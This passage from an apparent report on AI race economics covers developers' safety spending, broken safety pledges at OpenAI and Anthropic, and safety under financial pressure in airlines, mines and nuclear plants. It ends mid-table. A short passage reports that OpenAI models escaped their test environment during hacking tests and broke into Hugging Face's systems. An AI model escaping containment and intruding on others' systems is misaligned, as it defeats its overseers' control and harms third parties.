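No strength of contest produces the assumed speed if the race would take less than about 13 months or if the danger is below about 12%. With danger that low, the labs would put more than half of their chips into research even if speed didn't affect the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for catastrophic outcomes, though not specifically for an all-out race. Someone who shares those estimates has little reason to attribute the labs' speed mainly to the prize. The most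 robust result is that a shared rule slows the labs far more than they would slow on their own.

### What people did when they fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also studied an AI race, pairing 338 online participants who played for small stakes. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points. Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

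Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and those who generally liked taking risks were no more likely to choose it. The findings about rivals and falling behind come from analyses they decided on afterwards. The clearest is that participants copied their opponents. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 85% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

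The evidence that falling behind led people to take risks is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for participants' first choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that didn't. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, those further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

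The game's rules may also explain part of the result. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game to compare people with language models, a player who finishes behind never faces the setback. A participant who expected to lose could therefore choose Unsafe without risk, much as the owners of a nearly bankrupt company can gamble when its lenders will bear the loss.

The prize was the same for everyone and nobody could run out of money, so the experiment does not test the effect of weak returns. It is more relevant to a slump that hits one developer harder than its rivals. The laggard might then take more risks, and its rivals might copy it. Copying was the stronger of these two effects in the experiment.

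### A prize that does not depend on customers

Whether weak returns slow a race depends most on what the developers think they are racing for. If the prize is the profit from selling AI to insurers and retailers, poor returns for those customers make it smaller and delay it. But developers may expect most of the prize to come from AI that does AI research, which they can use themselves without waiting for other companies to reorganise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the expected cycle, in which AI helps to build better AI, which is better still at building the next generation. They think coding agents may already show the early stages of this cycle.

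Such a cycle would make a lead more valuable as the race went on. In Gan's model, research with the same number of chips is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, and the labs' stock of chips grows throughout. A lab with a three-month lead is 4% of the way along the capability scale when its rival starts, but about half the scale ahead when the leader finishes. A developer that expects this will fear falling three months behind, even in a year when its customers report no gains.

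Suppose that in the simple contest only $300 billion of the $900 billion prize comes from ordinary customers, and $600 billion comes from AI that improves AI. If the returns from customers come five years late, only the $300 billion loses value. Each developer then cuts its spending from $200 billion to about $175 billion, compared with $124 billion if the whole prize came five years late.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Some writers go further and argue that the first to build superintelligence could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, who point out that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. The same delay has kept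 adopters waiting. A lab with tireless AI researchers would still need customers who could use its inventions, unless the AI could also do the customers' reorganising.

Arriving first is also worth much less if rivals can steal or copy the leader's methods within weeks, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Gan shows that in the extreme case, where every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. The prize from AI that improves AI is therefore large only to the extent that a developer can keep its methods secret.

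A developer can believe in this prize and still lack the money to pursue it. Alphabet can fund the work from its own profits, but OpenAI will have to slow down if its investors stop believing in the prize, however large its managers think it is.

A government might fund AI development when investors would not. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Governments that think this way care about more than commercial returns, so a slump would restrain them less. But Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that an American rush could provoke such a race.

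## How much AI developers and others spend on safety

Developers in an AI race have to decide what share of their money to spend on preventing harm, but there is no agreed figure for this share. Companies rarely publish it, and one that wanted to would struggle to separate safety spending from other spending, because much safety work also improves the product.

### Four kinds of spending

Safety spending falls into four kinds, which differ in how much revenue they bring in.

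| Kind | Example | Does it bring in revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Product reliability and abuse prevention | Stopping a chatbot from inventing a refund policy, or blocking scammers | Yes, because customers leave products that embarrass them |
| Security | Keeping thieves away from customers' data and from the model itself | Partly, because business customers expect it and it protects the developer's lead |
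| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Checking whether a new model can break into company networks | Little directly, but regulators increasingly expect it |
| Research on controlling future systems | Working out how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are | Almost none soon |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that California, New York and the European Union drew on developers' own safety policies when they wrote their AI laws. A developer that sells in those places therefore has a legal reason to keep doing some testing, even if no customer asks for it.

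Research can also earn far more than anyone expected. OpenAI's researchers trained models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow human wishes. The same technique later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. An accountant could reasonably count that work as either safety or product development.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that nobody can draw an exact line between safety and capability research. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than count capability research as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026) make the same choice in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, treating anything that makes models more capable as capability work even if it also makes them safer.

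The counting rule can change safety's measured share of research spending severalfold. For example, a developer might spend $4 billion on research that only improves safety, $10 billion on research that improves both safety and capability, and $60 billion on research that only improves capability. Safety gets 5% of that budget under the strict rule, which counts only the first category, and 19% under a generous rule that also counts the second.

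### Counting people and publications

Staff are the easiest thing for an outsider to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated in March 2026 that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. But job titles are a poor guide to who works on safety. An engineer who makes a model less likely to delete a customer's files may not have "safety" in their title, and a safety researcher may spend half the year preparing a product launch.

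Headcounts also leave out computing power, which made up most of the spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to a breakdown by the research group Epoch AI cited in Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026). If a developer employed 300 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, it would spend $300 million on them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), and giving those researchers 6% of that would cost another $300 million. Anthropic has since spent $5 billion in a single quarter just on computing it rented at short notice, so each year the share of chips that safety researchers get matters more relative to their number.

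Publications are another sign of how much labs work on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) used a language model to judge from titles alone which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. Safety's share had been rising at OpenAI, seemed to be rising slightly at DeepMind, and was clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

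The Anthropic result is doubtful. One commenter on Finke's study pointed out that the count left out the many safety posts Anthropic publishes on a separate website. Another objected that developers publish little of their work on making leading models more capable, so no share of published work can show how they divide their effort. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke concedes that blog posts and papers are hardly comparable and that the margins of error nearly overlap. The study measures what companies chose to publish, which may be quite different from what they spent money on.

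### Counting chips

The best single figure for 2026 comes from Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Work that AI carried out largely by itself used about 12%.

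That 6% implies a ceiling in dollars. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, including $2 billion to match employee donations. If the rest had all gone to research computing, 6% of it would be less than $1 billion. The true amount is probably far smaller, since Anthropic also pays its staff and runs its models for customers. Salaries for safety researchers would be extra.

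The figure covers one week at one company, and Anthropic decided what to count. However, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that computing power is among the easiest parts of AI research to verify. Outside verification has only begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company, but it addressed a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An audit of safety spending would probably meet the same objection, because a full account of how a company uses its chips would also show rivals which research it is prioritising.

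Dean and Larsen want developers to regularly publish audited breakdowns of how they use their computing power, and they give an invented example. In it, 64% of a developer's computing power goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to research that doesn't improve capability, and 4% to software that detects misuse, while 7% is idle. Research that doesn't improve capability is about 6% of all research in the example. This matches Anthropic's figure but doesn't confirm it, because the example's numbers are invented.

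One decision could easily change such a total, as OpenAI's monitoring shows. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its riskiest work and adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If the system covered a third of OpenAI's research, it would add almost 7% to the computing power that all of OpenAI's research uses, which is more than Anthropic's entire safety share. Whether the monitoring counts as safety spending or as an ordinary running cost again depends on the definition. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it.

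Whether 6% is too little depends on how much a larger share would reduce risk, and the only estimates come from models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) extends the racing model to let a regulator move chips into safety research. Taking chips from customers, with more taken early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Also taking chips from capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on the earlier model's assumed level of danger and on the assumption that safety research works. They suggest that a developer could reduce the risk considerably without slowing its own research if it were willing to serve fewer customers.

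### Money from outside the companies

Charities and governments spend much less on AI safety than the developers earn. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's sales would reach that amount in about nine hours. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million, a little over one day of OpenAI's sales at the same rate, to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

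The British grant is about three years old and Open Philanthropy's programme nearly two, and neither is a yearly budget for the whole field. Grant totals are also imprecise because funders disagree about whether to include AI policy, university fellowships or work on biased algorithms. Newer donors may already have increased the scale of funding, since Anthropic's $2 billion for matching donations in one quarter is fifty times the size of Open Philanthropy's 2025 programme. Only part of that money will go to AI safety, and much of the donors' wealth depends on the price of AI shares.

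Some help from developers never appears in a safety budget. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). For an evaluator that runs thousands of long tests, this could be worth more than a cash grant.

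### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The only well-known promise to spend a set share of a developer's computing power on safety came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than they are. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. They also said OpenAI routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between quarterly budgets, and the shortage held back its more ambitious projects. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

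OpenAI's promise was loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year with most of the computing power coming at the end. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company starts with 100 units of computing power and triples its stock each year, a promise of 20 units is a fifth of the total in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the promise as one to AI safety in general, which would let it count other teams' work.

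OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders replied that they would focus on testing the models they were building rather than on theories about much later ones. This shifted the emphasis from research on future systems, which earns almost nothing, towards work that helps bring products to market.

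### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. The policy didn't set a safety budget, but it gave managers a strong reason to fund safety work, because falling behind on safeguards would halt training of the next model.

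Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The policy now includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, provisions for outside review, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

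The argument has some force if rivals would go ahead anyway, as in Tan's model. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it wrote the policy in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when competition gets tougher is worth little in a race. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company has since lost allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

### What developers have promised since

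OpenAI took the strongest action. In August 2026 it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In July, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment during hacking tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Then, on 7 August, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down.

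On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Five days later Anthropic published its computing figures and promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. But after reading the company's October filing to investors, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that the filing plays down what it would give up for safety. Meanwhile METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

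None of these promises sets aside a fixed share of money or chips for safety.

### Were these lean times?

A shortage of money can't explain either broken commitment. OpenAI refused its Superalignment team chips during ChatGPT's first boom, about a year after Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month it dropped its promise to pause (Blockchain News). Its annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, was then about $14 billion, and reached $47 billion by the end of May, according to Particle News.

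In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which ended the month before Anthropic's safety policy changed, about nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firms' productivity. Anthropic's own returns were excellent, so weak returns among AI users can't have influenced its safety policy by hurting its finances.

Pressure from rivals fits the Anthropic case better. The company gave this reason itself, and although a company may prefer a reason that shifts the blame, Anthropic told investors much the same in a filing eight months later. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI.

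Office politics may explain the OpenAI case as much as competition does. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. The team had then lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. However, one source said the problem had existed from the start.

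A boom can leave less computing power for safety research. When customers want more than a developer can supply, using chips for safety means giving up sales, even if the company has plenty of cash. Particle News reports that demand was straining Anthropic's supply of computing power in the spring of 2026. In the racing models, a slump has the opposite effect, because poor sales free up chips for research.

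OpenAI's costly measures of August 2026 don't show how a developer behaves when money is short either. Its annualised revenue had just risen 35% in less than a quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) collected. Investors began cutting their allocations to its fundraising only at the end of October, more than two months after the pause.

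## What happens to safety spending when money is tight

OpenAI and Anthropic broke their best-known safety commitments while money was plentiful, so their record doesn't show how they would act if it were tight. Suppose a developer budgets $200 billion for the race and $50 billion for safety, and its total budget then falls from $250 billion to $210 billion. If its managers refuse to cut race spending, safety gets the remaining $10 billion, so a 16% cut to the total budget becomes an 80% cut to safety.

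When a company protects its other work from cuts, safety loses a larger fraction of its budget the smaller its share is. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing. If a company with that split protected the other 94%, a 6% cut in the total could eliminate its safety work.

Managers might instead ask what the last dollar of each kind of spending brings in. Suppose that spending $s$ billion on safety is worth $50\ln s$ to the company, so that each doubling adds the same amount, about $35 billion. The last dollar spent on safety then brings in $50/s$. For the race, take the simple contest with a $900 billion prize and hold the rivals' spending at $400 billion. With the original budget, the last dollar brought in exactly one dollar in both places. With $210 billion the company does best if the two are equal again:

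$$\frac{900\times 400}{(x+400)^2}=\frac{50}{s},\qquad x+s=210$$

The solution is about $166 billion for the race and $44 billion for safety. Safety spending falls by 11% and race spending by 17%, so safety's share of the budget rises slightly.

The difference comes from how fast the value of the last dollar rises as spending falls. Cutting safety spending by 1% makes its last dollar 1% more valuable, while cutting race spending by 1% makes its last dollar only about two-thirds of 1% more valuable, so race spending is cut by a larger percentage. If safety's returns diminished slowly, so that the last dollar was worth $(50/s)^{1/4}$, safety spending would fall to about $35 billion. Managers who believe that a model slightly behind the best one earns nothing will see any cut to race spending as ruinous, so they will return to the first rule.

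The effect on safety spending also depends on why the budget fell. Suppose investors are still willing to pay, but the prize has shrunk from $900 billion to $784 billion. The company would then choose to spend $160 billion on the race and, if it values safety as much as before, keep safety spending at $50 billion. Its total would again be $210 billion.

| Why and how the company cuts to $210 billion | Race ($ billion) | Safety ($ billion) | Change in safety |
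|---|---|---|---|
| Money short, race protected | 200 | 10 | −80% |
| Money short, safety's returns tail off slowly | 175 | 35 | −29% |
| Money short, safety worth $50\ln s$ | 166 | 44 | −11% |
| Prize smaller, money not short | 160 | 50 | 0% |

These calculations include only the benefits of safety spending to the company. Suppose people outside the company gain nine times as much. Cutting safety spending from $50 billion to $44 billion then costs the company about $6 billion in lost benefits and everyone else about $53 billion. Safety work that benefits only outsiders gives the company no return to weigh against spending on the race. A company may still fund such work when it has money to spare, because its managers or staff care about it, but they will find it hard to defend in a lean year. Research on controlling future systems is closest to this kind of work, and stopping a chatbot from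 inventing refund policies is furthest from it.

Nobody has measured these curves for an AI developer, but other industries have had enough years of tight budgets to show which row of the table companies tend to resemble.

### Airlines after a bad year

An airline that postpones maintenance or trains its pilots less may have more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits. Using the previous year matters because an accident itself costs money, which lowers profits in the year it happens. Rose also controlled for the number and average length of flights, each airline's experience, and changes that affected all airlines at once, such as better aircraft.

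An operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is borderline statistically significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which makes it hard to argue that the link exists only because some managers are good at both profits and safety.

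The link between profit margins and accidents was strongest at the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. There was no clear effect at the six largest. Accidents are too rare to establish that difference firmly, but it also appears in reports of lesser incidents between 1981 and 1986. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines can raise money more easily.

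These explanations lead to different predictions for AI companies. If access to money protects safety, Alphabet should behave like a large airline, and OpenAI, despite its size, like a small one. If supervision protects safety, then safety has little protection at either company, since no government inspects AI developers as closely as the FAA inspects airlines.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study, Madsen's analysis of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Rose's model assumes that every point of margin has the same proportional effect, so it could not have detected this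 pattern. If Madsen is right, the most dangerous airlines are those that can still reach their profit goals by making small cuts. An AI developer slightly behind its forecast before a fundraising round may then be more tempted to cut safety than one whose plans have collapsed.

### Debt and injuries at work

The broadest evidence comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which matched the injury records of American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the listed companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that made someone miss at least a day of work were 6.5% higher. The study compared each workplace with itself over time, so the result can't come from indebted companies owning more dangerous workplaces.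 Injuries were also related to past debt but not future debt, so they probably didn't cause the borrowing.

Debt is only a rough sign that money is short, and the link between injuries and cash flow disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Event | Who it affected | Effect on injuries of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
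|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Companies with large debts falling due | 11.9% more with less cash |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Other kinds of workplace owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash |

These percentages are scaled up. The tax holiday and the credit freeze changed cash flow by only about 30% of a standard deviation, and the measured change in injuries was 2 to 3%. Each test also has its own weakness. Companies hit by the credit freeze were already trending differently from the rest, and the oil test covers only 19 companies. Still, a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three different groups of companies.

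Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure. Serious accidents are rare, so managers can rarely show investors that training prevented one. The cuts seem to have been expensive, since companies with injury rates one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less. Badly run companies may have both more injuries and lower values, so this doesn't prove that injuries lowered companies' values. But the result fits the idea that companies short of cash cut spending that would have paid for itself.

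An older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer breaches of safety rules at companies with more debt. Their sample was small, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a company can cut safety in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule. This suggests that AI developers short of money would be less likely to cut testing required by law than safety work nobody checks.

Cohn and Wardlaw measured injuries, not safety budgets, so their percentages don't show how deeply companies cut. AI safety research takes even longer than workplace training to produce benefits, and those benefits are harder to measure, so it is probably even easier to cut. Employers also bear part of the cost of a workplace injury, through downtime, lawsuits and higher wages for dangerous jobs, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. But the companies in the study were not dividing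 money between safety and a race, so their injury rates don't show which of the two an AI developer would cut more.

### Busy mines and idle mines

A slump leaves companies with less money but also less pressure to produce. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates the two effects in American metal mines, using swings in world metal prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, because stopping work to make something safe meant giving up more valuable output. But shocks that brought a mine more cash without making its output more valuable reduced injuries. A shortage of money is therefore bad for safety, as it was at the companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied, but in mining the pressure to produce generally mattered more.

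If lower prices work in the same way, a slump would on balance make mines safer. The same could happen at an AI developer that has been using new chips to serve customers as fast as it can get them, provided it still has money when demand falls. But much of the pressure on developers comes from the race, and weak sales would ease that pressure only if they also made winning look less valuable.

### Nuclear plants after the sale

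From the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear power plants passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these plants with those that stayed with utilities, before and after the sales, and found that safety had improved at the plants that were sold. Critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

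An earlier version in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013) estimates that unplanned changes in power fell by 17%, fires by 46%, serious enforcement actions by 35% and workers' average exposure to radiation by 18%. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they rule out more than a moderate worsening in safety. The plants also ran more of the time, which by itself gives more opportunity for accidents.

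Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. Nuclear fuel is cheap, and running a nuclear plant cost about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against about 4.1 cents at a fossil-fuel steam plant, so each day of shutdown lost the owner a large profit. A regulated utility could pass some of that loss on to its customers, but the new owners couldn't. The profit motive improves safety where the same maintenance prevents both shutdowns and accidents, but any owner will do too little of the maintenance that only prevents accidents.

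The improvement may be smaller than Hausman found. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects problems in the data on unplanned shutdowns and finds a much smaller effect, which becomes insignificant when 2008 and 2009 are left out. That leaves little evidence that private owners made the plants safer, but it doesn't support the critics either.

The plant sales also don't test what happens when money is tight, because the plants were earning large operating profits. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warned that an owner facing imminent closure might skip repairs because it would have no future profits to protect. The result also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and nobody could measure the risk of a meltdown directly. These limits weaken the comparison with AI. A developer whose model keeps failing loses revenue much as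 a plant does during an outage, so reliability work should survive commercial pressure. But few governments can shut down an unsafe model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, and a developer near failure also has reasons to take more risks.

### Research in a recession

Some safety work is research, and companies treat research differently from maintenance. Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, studied 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms that could borrow easily invested more in research when business was bad. The usual explanation is that research takes resources away from fewer sales at such times, as when an AI developer has idle chips. Firms with tighter credit showed the opposite pattern, and research fell sharply in recessions at the most constrained firms. The reversal appeared only in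 industries that relied heavily on outside finance or had few physical assets to offer lenders as security.

OpenAI fits that description closely, since it depends on investors and rents most of its computing, while Alphabet is more like the firms that could do extra research in a slump. The same industry-wide slump could therefore lead one developer to expand its safety research and another to cut it deeply. We can't tell from the French data how a constrained developer would divide its cuts between safety research and research to make models more capable. Both would be under pressure, but only capability research helps to win the next round of funding.

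### Donors who own AI shares

Charities and independent researchers might fill the gap if developers cut back, but much of their money comes from the same boom. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued before the 2026 falls that the wealth of many AI safety donors moves with AI shares. Some donors owned shares in Meta or stakes in Anthropic, and other speculative investments would probably fall along with AI shares. He compared the danger to what happened in 2022, when a cryptocurrency crash hurt the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work.

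Suppose a donor has $10 billion, $6 billion of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If AI shares halve and everything else falls by a fifth, the donor has $6.2 billion left, and 5% of that is $310 million instead of $500 million. The donor could keep grants at about $500 million by giving 8%, but the fund would run down sooner.

The link between safety funding and AI companies' finances grew stronger in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports the evaluator Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The next wave of money, which Stan puts at $40 billion a year, depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since listed, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Even if only a small part of that money goes to AI safety, it would far exceed the $40 million programme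 that Open Philanthropy ran in 2025.

Other causes are now exposed to the same risk. In October, Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that some of the gains from those investments would pay for mosquito nets.

Grantmakers know about the problem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that two of the field's main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily exposed to AI financially, as are the OpenAI Foundation and the developers' own employees. Another commenter wondered whether this mattered, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had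 stalled.

The standard defence of holding AI shares is what donors call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the danger is greater but the donors are richer, and if it stalls, they are poorer but have more time. But Todd points out that past investment has already paid for much of the coming growth in computing power, so a cut in spending might take a couple of years to slow AI down. Donors would lose money at once, so during those years models could keep improving while charities and the developers' safety teams were both short of funds.

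### Grants in the autumn of 2026

The autumn falls were a small test, and so far grant-making seems to have continued. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* was looking for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, and took applications until 23 October. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* took applications for grants, office space and computing until 31 October.

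But all three calls opened before the worst of the falls, so they reflect what funders planned while shares were near their peak. Astralis promised decisions within eight weeks of an application, so its last applicants should hear by mid-December. A cut would show up first in the size of those awards and in whether funders announce new calls in early 2027.

Grants would probably lag behind share prices. Funders often commit money for several years, and employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months to sell their shares. Donations from Anthropic's listing may therefore depend more on its share price in mid-2027 than on the fall in November. A short slump might not affect charities, but a long one would reduce their funding just as their existing grants ran out.

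### Who would be believed after a crash?

Todd also worried about credibility. People who had warned loudly about powerful AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and lawmakers would feel less urgency. He thought this reaction would be irrational. If AI share prices halved, he might push back his own forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but he would hardly change his view of how much society should spend on AI safety. Lost funding and lost credibility could also make each other worse, because cancelled projects hurt morale and critics would have an easier target.

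*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts nearly the opposite. It expects that a crash would leave the AI companies short of money and distracted, journalists would turn on them, and public anger over wasted money would make restrictions easier to pass. It expects difficulty for people who had worked inside the companies and governments on the assumption that AI would soon be extremely capable.

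The end of the dot-com boom gives some support to both. Congress passed a strict law on company accounts in July 2002, within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy, so a crash can produce regulation. But the law dealt with the misleading accounts that had just cost investors their savings. After an AI crash, legislators might well act against misleading revenue figures and circular financing but have little interest in testing models for dangerous abilities, particularly if the crash had persuaded them that the models were overrated.

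## When unreliable AI gives firms a reason to pay for safety

If firms get weak returns from AI because it makes mistakes, leaks data or exposes them to lawsuits, developers have a reason to spend more on safety. A bank that won't let an AI agent handle its customers' accounts would pay well for one it could trust. This reasoning contradicts the claim that weak returns shrink safety budgets. How far it holds depends on how many of the firms holding back are waiting for safer AI rather than something else.

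### What holds firms back

*AI Adoption Research*, a phone survey of 3,500 firms conducted for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in early 2025, reports that the most common obstacles were having found no use for AI and lacking the skills. Far fewer firms named ethical concerns, but 80% of those that did called them significant, the highest figure for any obstacle. Multiplying the share of firms that named each obstacle by the share of those that called it significant gives a fairer ranking. By this measure, about 44% of all firms were significantly held back by having no use for AI, 36% by skills, 20% by unclear regulation and 18% by ethical concerns.

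Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked only firms that had considered AI but not adopted it why they decided against it. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* and AI World give the 2025 results. Legal and privacy worries rank much higher in this group, but it includes only about 11% of EU firms. Firms deterred by legal uncertainty make up 6% of all firms, or 7.5% by the figures in Euronews (2026). *Barriers to AI use* (2026), by the software company Pigment, is the only one of these surveys to list bad output as a separate obstacle.

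| Obstacle | EU firms that considered AI (BCCI, AI World) | UK firms (DSIT) | US, UK, French and German respondents (Pigment) |
|---|---|---|---|
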